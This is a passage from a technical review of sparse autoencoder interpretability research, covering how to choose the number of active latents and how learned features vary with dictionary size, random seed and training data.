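Gao and colleagues measured how fast it falls. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the share of variance left unexplained, where $n$ is the number of latents:

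$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k) .$$

For 65,536 latents, this gives an error of 0.445 at k = 32, 0.401 at 64, 0.362 at 128 and 0.327 at 256. Each doubling of k reduces the error by about a tenth, and the curve has no bend to suggest where to stop increasing k. The second term, the error that remains however large the dictionary is, also falls as k rises.

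The formula holds only for small k, and both extremes are useless. Once k equals the number of dimensions, any set of that many linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, whether or not the directions mean anything. At k = 1, a dictionary with infinitely many directions could do the same by having one for every possible activation. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". (It would have no error at all, so the second term can't hold for dictionaries of unlimited size.)

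### How a low k rewards the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that if k is too low, the dictionary with the lowest error is not the true one.

Two features are enough to show this. Let their directions $a$ and $b$ be at right angles, and let each feature have strength 1 when it is active. On 40% of inputs only $a$ is active, on 20% only $b$, and on 40% both. An SAE has room for two directions. It could learn the true pair, or it could learn $a$ and the mixture $m = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The squared errors, with the best non-negative strengths, are:

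| Activation | Share of inputs | $\{a, b\}$, k = 1 | $\{a, m\}$, k = 1 | $\{a, b\}$, k = 2 | $\{a, m\}$, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a + b$ | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With k = 1, the true dictionary has to leave out one feature whenever both are active, which gives an average error of 0.4. The mixed dictionary represents those inputs exactly and has an error only when $b$ occurs alone, so its average error is 0.1. Turning the mixture $m$ from 45 degrees another 7 degrees towards $b$ lowers this to 0.088. With k = 2, the true dictionary has no error, while the mixed one still can't represent $b$ alone, because $b = 1.41\,m - a$ requires a negative strength.

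Gradient descent moves towards such mixtures even if it starts at the true dictionary. Suppose the SAE uses the latent for $a$ whenever both features are active. Tilting that latent 6 degrees towards $b$ adds 0.004 to the average error on inputs where $a$ occurs alone, but removes 0.083 on inputs with both. In general, a small tilt of size $\varepsilon$ from feature $i$ towards feature $j$ changes the expected error by about

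$$-2\,\varepsilon\,P\;\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j] ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is active but left out, and the expectation is the average product of the two strengths on those inputs. The cost of the tilt on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always pays. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that if some inputs have more than k active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

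Like the example, their proof assumes tied weights and leaves out the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. This vector can supply the average contribution of the missing features, which probably explains why uncorrelated features did not mix in their experiments, although the proof implies that they should.

### Conventions and reading budgets

Many researchers choose a k that others have used. The benchmark paper *SAEBench* describes 20 to 200 active latents as the conventional range, because earlier work had found the most interpretable latents there. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4o using the TopK design from Gao and colleagues, with k set to 64.

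Researchers can reduce the number of latents they have to read without training with a lower k. At k = 200, a 500-token reply has 100,000 active latents, but a researcher can choose to read just the strongest 20 for each token. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE's strongest latents give a usable partial reconstruction, which improves as weaker ones are added, up to the k used in training. For ReLU SAEs, they sometimes got better results by training with a weak penalty and cutting the number of latents afterwards than by training with a strong penalty.

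For some uses, the sparsity level hardly matters. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to generate varied training data for language models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 65,536 latents, raising k from 10 to 40 lowered the reconstruction error but only mildly changed the performance of the models trained on the data. This is weak evidence about whether the latents match the network's features, since a latent that mixes related concepts may also help vary the data.

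### The shortest description

A more principled rule treats an SAE as a way of compressing activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose in *Interpretability as Compression* to choose the SAE that needs the fewest bits to describe an activation to within a given error. For each active latent, the description has to state which latent it is and how strong it is. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, the length is at most about

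$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

Lowering L0 shortens the list of active features needed to describe each activation. But keeping the same reconstruction error with a lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary, so each entry in the list needs more bits to specify which feature is active. The total description length can therefore be smallest at a moderate L0, whereas reconstruction error generally keeps falling as L0 rises.

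Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2. A public SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with an L0 of 1. They put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only 2,006. The formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to the roughly 1,999 bits for the entry, whereas the published figure comes from multiplying them. The SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while they treat the other two descriptions as exact.

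Their experiment on handwritten digits is more convincing. They trained SAEs with different sizes and sparsity levels but the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned whole digits resembling images in the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

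The rule also counteracts some feature splitting. In the two-feature example, a dictionary with three directions, $a$, $b$ and $m$, reconstructs every input perfectly with one active latent, whereas the true pair needs 1.4 on average. Sparsity therefore favors adding the mixture $m$. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare description lengths by adding up the entropy of each latent's on-off state, which is the average number of bits needed to record it. The true pair has the shorter description, at 1.69 bits compared with 2.66 for the three directions.

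Choosing the dictionary that needs the fewest bits gives a compact description of the data, but its latents may differ from the features the network uses. For example, if features $a$ and $b$ each occur alone on 5% of inputs and together on 40%, a dictionary with separate latents for $a$, $b$ and their combination needs 1.54 bits per input, compared with 1.99 for one with only $a$ and $b$. The rule would then give the combination its own latent, even if the network represents the two features separately.

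The rule also requires someone to decide first how much error to accept, because it compares SAEs with the same error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can't select an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because changing L0 alone changes the error.

### Letting each activation set its own level

Other methods try to avoid using a single k. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear classifier to estimate a text's complexity from the model's activation, then converts the estimate into a k for that input. Complex texts get more latents, and one training run replaces a series of runs at different sparsity levels. But someone still has to choose the smallest and largest k, and the number of active features in a text may not rise in proportion to its complexity score.

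Another method uses the length of the activation to set the number of active latents. If the active directions were all at right angles, the squared strengths would add up to the squared length of the activation, so the SAE can add latents until the two match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that these SAEs, called AFA SAEs, tend to use far more latents than most researchers consider practical. In *ClasSAE* (2026), one settled at about 1,184 active latents, while most of the SAEs it was compared with had about 380. It explained 99.1% of the variance, only slightly more than the 98.6% explained by the best of the others. When active directions overlap, the method's assumption fails, and its choice of sparsity is no less arbitrary than a fixed k.

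### Peak scores on benchmark tasks

One could choose k by how useful the resulting SAE is, but the best value differs from task to task.

Gao and colleagues found that different measures favoured different values of k on GPT-2 Small. They had 61 labelled properties, such as the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each one. The scores rose with k and then fell. Simple word patterns described the latents best when k was small. But when they switched off individual latents, the effects on the model's output were more concentrated for SAEs trained with a larger k. This trend reversed at k = 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

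*SAEBench* tested this much more broadly, with over 200 SAEs, seven training methods and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Its results for Gemma 2 2B were:

- A lower L0 often made latents easier to describe, as judged by a language model.
- A moderate L0 was sometimes best for sparse probing and for removing misleading cues from classifiers.
- A higher L0 reduced feature absorption and improved reconstruction.
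- Two tests of whether latents separate concepts did best with an L0 above 400.

One of the two tests that favored a high L0 checks whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The other switches off the latents for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. *SAEBench* suggests that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make such targeted changes harder. This agrees with the two-feature example, although the benchmark doesn't test the explanation.

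*SAEBench* recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks. This recommendation depends on how much weight each task gets, and the paper warns that any single combined score would require arbitrary weights. It also found that the sparsity-reconstruction curve did not reliably predict performance on the tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, had mediocre reconstructions but the best scores on several tests, though this advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

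Choosing the k with the peak score can find a good setting for a task, but it doesn't ensure that the features are correct. On Chanin's synthetic data, SAEs with quite inaccurate directions had near-perfect probing scores.

### Too few and too many active latents

The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* begin with data for which the right L0 is known. In the smallest experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features at right angles to one another, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise independent. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly.

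They then started an SAE at this perfect solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of active latents. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the shared feature, but not of one another's features. When the shared feature tended not to occur with the others, this component was negative. The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below the true value. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

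Negative mixing is particularly worrying for language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear in the same text. Such a latent would be hard to label correctly, and adding its direction to an activation would also push the model away from Harry Potter.

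Their larger experiment had 50 features, random correlations and an average of 11 active features. Again, an SAE with the correct L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. With too many active latents, the SAE can find other solutions that reconstruct well, whereas with too few, training favors mixing.

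An SAE built with the 50 true directions and restricted to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11. A researcher comparing the two on a sparsity-reconstruction curve would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Better reconstruction at the same L0 is evidence of better features only if that L0 is high enough, and the curve can't show whether it is.

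Errors from a low L0 are also hard to undo. When training began with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When the L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, many features were still wrong at the end. This favors training methods that start with many active latents and increase the sparsity gradually, as Anthropic's does.

The correct L0 depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network's features. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Some mixing always remained, because a dictionary that is too small causes hedging at any sparsity level. Similarly, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger synthetic benchmark, about 34 features were active at a time, but an L0 of 25 worked well for most of the SAEs, which had far fewer latents than there were features.

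### A test for language models

In a language model nobody can compare latents with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap. They measure this by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $m$ directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

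In the two-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the true pair and 0.71 for $a$ and the mixture. In an experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at the correct L0 of 11, and at roughly that L0 when the true directions overlapped.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, much as in the synthetic data. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0, with the minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks also peaked.

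At layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, whereas all BatchTopK latents share one.

This evidence suggests that many popular SAEs have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the public SAEs with a known L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100. Some SAEs in the newer Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 releases are also below 100.

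The case for a minimum near 200 is weaker than the case against very low values. The method was originally to find the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$, but for Gemma it became to find a bend in the curve, which a researcher has to judge by eye. The proof behind the metric assumes that the true features are at right angles to each other. If related features have related directions, a correct dictionary should contain some overlap, and the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out bad values, alongside other tests. They examined only a few layers of two small models, so the claim about most public SAEs is an extrapolation.

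The agreement with sparse probing is not conclusive, because probing scores can fall at low L0 without any mixing. A latent with exactly the right direction will still miss its concept if stronger latents fill all the active slots. The sharp rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better evidence of mixing, since missed detections alone would not make the directions overlap. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence against an L0 of 10 or 20 for these SAEs, but much weaker evidence for preferring 200 to 100.

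Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that they consider its usefulness limited.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Two SAEs can have the same average L0 but very different mixtures of common and rare latents. Average L0 is the sum, over all latents, of the share of tokens on which each one fires. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to it, as much as 300 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

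Researchers have often regarded dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, as training faults. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active latents, dense latents reappeared. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, although the test doesn't show that each latent has the right direction.

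Sun and colleagues identified what some of these frequently active features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from other tokens. In layers near the end of the model, some make all tokens that start with a particular letter more likely, and a few affect how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

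Some dense latents had no fixed topic. One pair of latents with opposite directions separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another, so a permanent label such as "casino" would be wrong for either latent. Sun and colleagues changed the activation along such pairs and asked a language model which topic the new text continued. For this pair, the answer was unclear in only 4% of cases when the model saw examples from the same text, but in 71% when the examples came from other texts.

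At layer 25, 20% of the dense latents (21 of them) promoted or suppressed particular letters, which implies about 100 dense latents in total. Together, these account for at least 10 active latents on an average token. In an SAE with k = 20, such signals could take up half of the active latents, leaving only the other half to describe anything specific to the text.

Penalizing frequent latents, as Gemma Scope 2 does, makes the dictionary sparser but can't remove the frequent signals from the language model, so the SAE has to divide them among other latents or leave them in its reconstruction error. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Some dense latents may therefore represent real signals, while others may result from setting L0 too high.

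Both errors may occur in the same SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activations point along each latent's direction. Most of these values were closer to zero with an L0 of 750 than with 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of large values also appeared. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. If so, no single threshold would have been right for all latents.

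### Which parts of the choice are arbitrary

The number of labels someone is willing to read is a matter of convenience. Using the same average number of active features for every kind of text is also a matter of convenience, because a list of punctuation marks and a legal argument may not involve the same number of features.

The acceptable error is also arbitrary, and the same error can look small or large depending on the scale. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents. The model kept 98.2% of its predictive performance on a common scale where zero is the performance with the activations deleted, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A rule such as "use the smallest k with an acceptable error" would give very different values of k depending on which figure was used.

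Some values of k are still worse than others. On synthetic data, too low an L0 made every latent a mixture of features. These mixtures had lower error but were still incorrect. The mixing depends on the features and the training objective, not on the reader's preferences. For Gemma 2 2B, there is good evidence against using 10 or 20 active latents, but the choice between 100 and 400 depends much more on the task.

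The evidence also doesn't point to one correct sparsity level for each network. In synthetic data, a smaller dictionary needed a lower L0, but Peng and colleagues found that feature splitting decreased in their smaller dictionaries when they raised k to the level used for the larger ones. These results may concern different errors, and nobody has combined them into a rule that sets k and dictionary size together. For a fixed dictionary of J-lens vectors, one can stop adding vectors when the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would, but this rule also depends on the dictionary. A TopK SAE with k = 50 has 50 active latents for every activation because someone chose that number, so it is not an estimate of how many concepts the model was using.

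## How the features found change with dictionary size, random seed and data

If an SAE recovers a network's own features, training a second SAE on the same network should produce largely the same latents. Researchers have tested this by changing one setting at a time: the number of latents, the random seed (which determines the SAE's initial weights), or the text used to record the activations. The network stays the same, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from how they were trained.

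Counting shared latents requires a rule for when two latents are the same. Most of these studies compare directions and accept a pair if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Although this threshold would be very lenient in two or three dimensions, it allows practically no chance matches in 768 dimensions, where the best match for a direction among 32,768 random ones has a similarity of only about 0.15.

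### Feature splitting and missing concepts

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an example from that work. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Similarly, larger dictionaries had latents for particular kinds of mathematics in place of one for mathematical text in general.

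This feature splitting isn't necessarily a flaw in the method, since the small dictionary could be a coarser version of the large one. But nothing in these examples suggests that splitting would stop at some dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All three had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. Many of the latents were dead on a sample of 10 million tokens:

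| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Some latents may have been dead because of flaws in training, and Templeton and colleagues expected to reduce the number of these. But a latent for something mentioned once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it worked properly.

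The smallest of these SAEs had a latent for popular tourist attractions, which fired on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest had a latent specifically for the Golden Gate Bridge, which looks like splitting. Leask and colleagues also mention that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A larger dictionary might therefore divide up old concepts, add new ones, or do both.

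### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a way to tell these cases apart. They asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can add the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to the reconstruction of a small one, which they call stitching. The error falls if the latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, and rises if the small SAE already has an equivalent latent, because the same contribution is then counted twice. For example, if the correct contribution is 2 and both latents supply it, the total is 4, which is as far off as the 0 from having neither.

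Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used similarity of direction as a shortcut. On GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error when added, and those above 0.7 usually increased it. On Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. The right threshold for a match can therefore differ between models, although most studies use 0.7 for all of them.

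The SAE with 1,536 latents, for example, had a latent for the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it was inactive. The larger SAE's error was also higher on these inputs, but by half as much. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart, and adding those to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

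Small SAEs therefore miss some concepts altogether, as expected for a dictionary of 768 directions. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one, the number of active latents almost always fell. Some of these replacements were ordinary splits, but other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them.

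Training for sparsity favors such combinations, as with "sidewalktree". In their example of three colors and three shapes, six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time. If the dictionary instead has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", only one has to be active at a time, even if the network represents color and shape separately.

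### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It described the direction for "Albert Einstein" as a mixture of scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It described the direction for "rugby" as a mixture of sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

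A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing each part with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that the directions in a large dictionary have a common structure, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a feature of the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A network could also have a dedicated Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germans because these concepts have similar effects on its predictions, and a meta-SAE would break that direction down too.

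Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommended trying several sizes for each task. In their probing tests, the best size varied by dataset. But they kept sparsity almost constant as they changed dictionary size. The average number of latents active at once (L0) rose only from 35 to 44 as the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304 latents. In synthetic data, larger dictionaries needed a higher L0, so the combinations may result from allowing too few active latents rather than from size itself.

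### Training again with a different seed

Changing only the seed gives a simpler test, because neither dictionary should be more detailed than the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

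They then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, using an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the directions and once for the encoder's detecting vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

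The similarities fell into two clusters, close matches and poor ones, so a somewhat different threshold probably wouldn't change the result much. Letting each latent match its nearest neighbor, even if another latent had the same one, gave nearly the same result as one-to-one pairing.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The nine SAEs therefore contained about 103,000 unmatched latents, three times as many as a single SAE has in total. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero.

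Many of the unmatched latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label could predict fairly well where it fired. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short pieces of words, often in other languages. Matched latents had better labels on average, but each training run evidently misses some concepts that another run finds.

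The share of latents in common fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once. It rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from SAEs that haven't finished training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and many were much smaller, which helps explain why they found matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size.

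However, greater agreement doesn't mean the L1 SAEs are more accurate. The L1 penalty breaks ties between equally short descriptions, so it can lead every run to the same answer even if that answer is wrong.

### What the unmatched latents do

A low share of matching latents matters less if the latents that fail to match are unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. The latents that reappeared reliably carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text.

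Unstable latents differed individually from run to run, but together they covered similar low-dimensional regions of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which a true feature occupied several dimensions. Different SAEs found the same subspace but divided it differently.

For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can describe any point in it using non-negative strengths. A second SAE that learns the same directions rotated by 60 degrees can describe the same points. But each of its directions is 60 degrees from the nearest ones in the first SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. A researcher comparing individual latents would conclude that the SAEs had learned different features, even though both sets of latents span the same plane.

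This can't fully explain the mismatches in only two dimensions. If five or more directions are evenly spaced in a plane, each stays within 36 degrees of a counterpart after any rotation, so all of them would match. Filling a subspace with more dimensions that densely takes many more directions, so mismatches are easier to produce there.

### Archetypal SAEs

One remedy is to restrict which directions an SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied image networks and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries under the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model, with different seeds scored only 0.54. Fel and colleagues took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survived and half were new. But an average of 0.54 could also mean that every concept changed somewhat, so it isn't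 comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations. There are far too many activations to use all of them, so Fel and colleagues first summarized them as 32,000 cluster centers. With one direction in each row of $D$ and one center in each row of $C$, their relaxed version is

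$$D = W C + \Lambda ,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation from the average. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves the centers alone.

The relaxed version raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 while explaining 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK. Two older factorization methods were about as stable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance. The restriction therefore barely reduced reconstruction quality, at least for a dictionary of 2,000 concepts.

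Some of the improvement may come from how the test works. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centers, so runs that use the same centers would start from the same dictionary whatever the seed. The learned directions were also much more alike than those in the TopK dictionary. One axis accounted for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK (calculated from the stable rank). Directions that share a large component are more similar to each other, which makes a high average similarity easier to reach.

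A separate test is more persuasive because the correct answers are known. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. TopK SAEs were right 81–83% of the time and relaxed archetypal SAEs 94–96%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is rather poor and the improvement is large. But the dictionaries had exactly as many latents as there were objects, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a real network.

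### A search for features that persist

Peng and colleagues made a different prediction about the same instability. Their recovery principle implies that a dictionary should find the most common features first, so two dictionaries should share the common features even if their rare ones differ. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with about 90 million texts. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, and increased k with size from 32 to 128.

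They called a direction persistent if it had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. At 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions were persistent, so they had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries. The figures were lower at the other sizes for which they also ran controls:

| Latents (original k) | Gemini, same size with new seed | Gemini, persistent | Gemini, persistent from k = 128 | Nemotron, persistent | Nemotron, persistent from k = 128 |
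|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 92% | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 (32) | 87% | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 (64) | 54% | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

The first column of percentages is a rough baseline for persistence. At 32,768 latents, only 54% of the Gemini directions reappeared when only the seed changed, and 48% persisted in both larger dictionaries, so most of the loss at this size would have occurred without any change in size. The number of persistent Gemini directions still grew with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, which fits the prediction that larger dictionaries contain more stable features.

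Common features were also more likely to persist. For SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Paulo and Belrose had found that their most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine SAEs and their rarest in only one, but some unmatched latents fired more often than the shared ones.

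### Different training texts

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: all the datasets together, those built from Wikipedia, the rest, and two groups made by dividing the same datasets at random. For each pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the SAEs' directions matched.

For comparison, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on each collection. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%. The overlap between SAEs is therefore not just what any method would find in similar data.

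This comparison is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. Where the data vary almost equally in several directions, a small change in the data can rotate the principal components freely within the space those directions span, so SAE features can easily be more stable than most principal components. And only two of the ten pairs of collections share no datasets. Still, in those two pairs, SAE features that were common in both collections were much more likely to match, as predicted.

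### Lost parent features

The third prediction, about feature splitting, is that a broad feature that disappears into narrower ones as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough for all of them. Peng and colleagues tested this with first letters of words, countries and continents, and biological classifications. For each category, they chose the single latent that detected it best, then measured its accuracy on held-out examples. On average, detection was best in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies.

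The letter "a" shows the loss and return most clearly. For the Gemini latent that best detected words starting with "a", the share of words it caught was:

| Latents | Words with "ah" | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the missing words. Their directions also included part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, "a" and the two-letter prefixes each had their own latent, and the general one fired on nearly everything again.

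Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is either a cat or a dog. An SAE with only one latent available for these features learns a mixture that is mostly "pet", and that latent fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so neither latent fires on all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. But each pet then needs two active latents instead of one, so a low k can favor the mixtures even in a large dictionary.

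A control by Peng and colleagues suggests that the parent feature returned in the largest SAE mainly because k, the limit on active latents, was higher, rather than because the dictionary was larger. The SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents had a k of 32, whereas the largest had a k of 128. When they trained smaller SAEs with a k of 128, the temporary loss of the parent disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

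However, raising k lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table, by up to 16 percentage points. The setting that kept broad features intact was therefore usually not the one whose directions best matched those of larger dictionaries.

### How much the studies disagree

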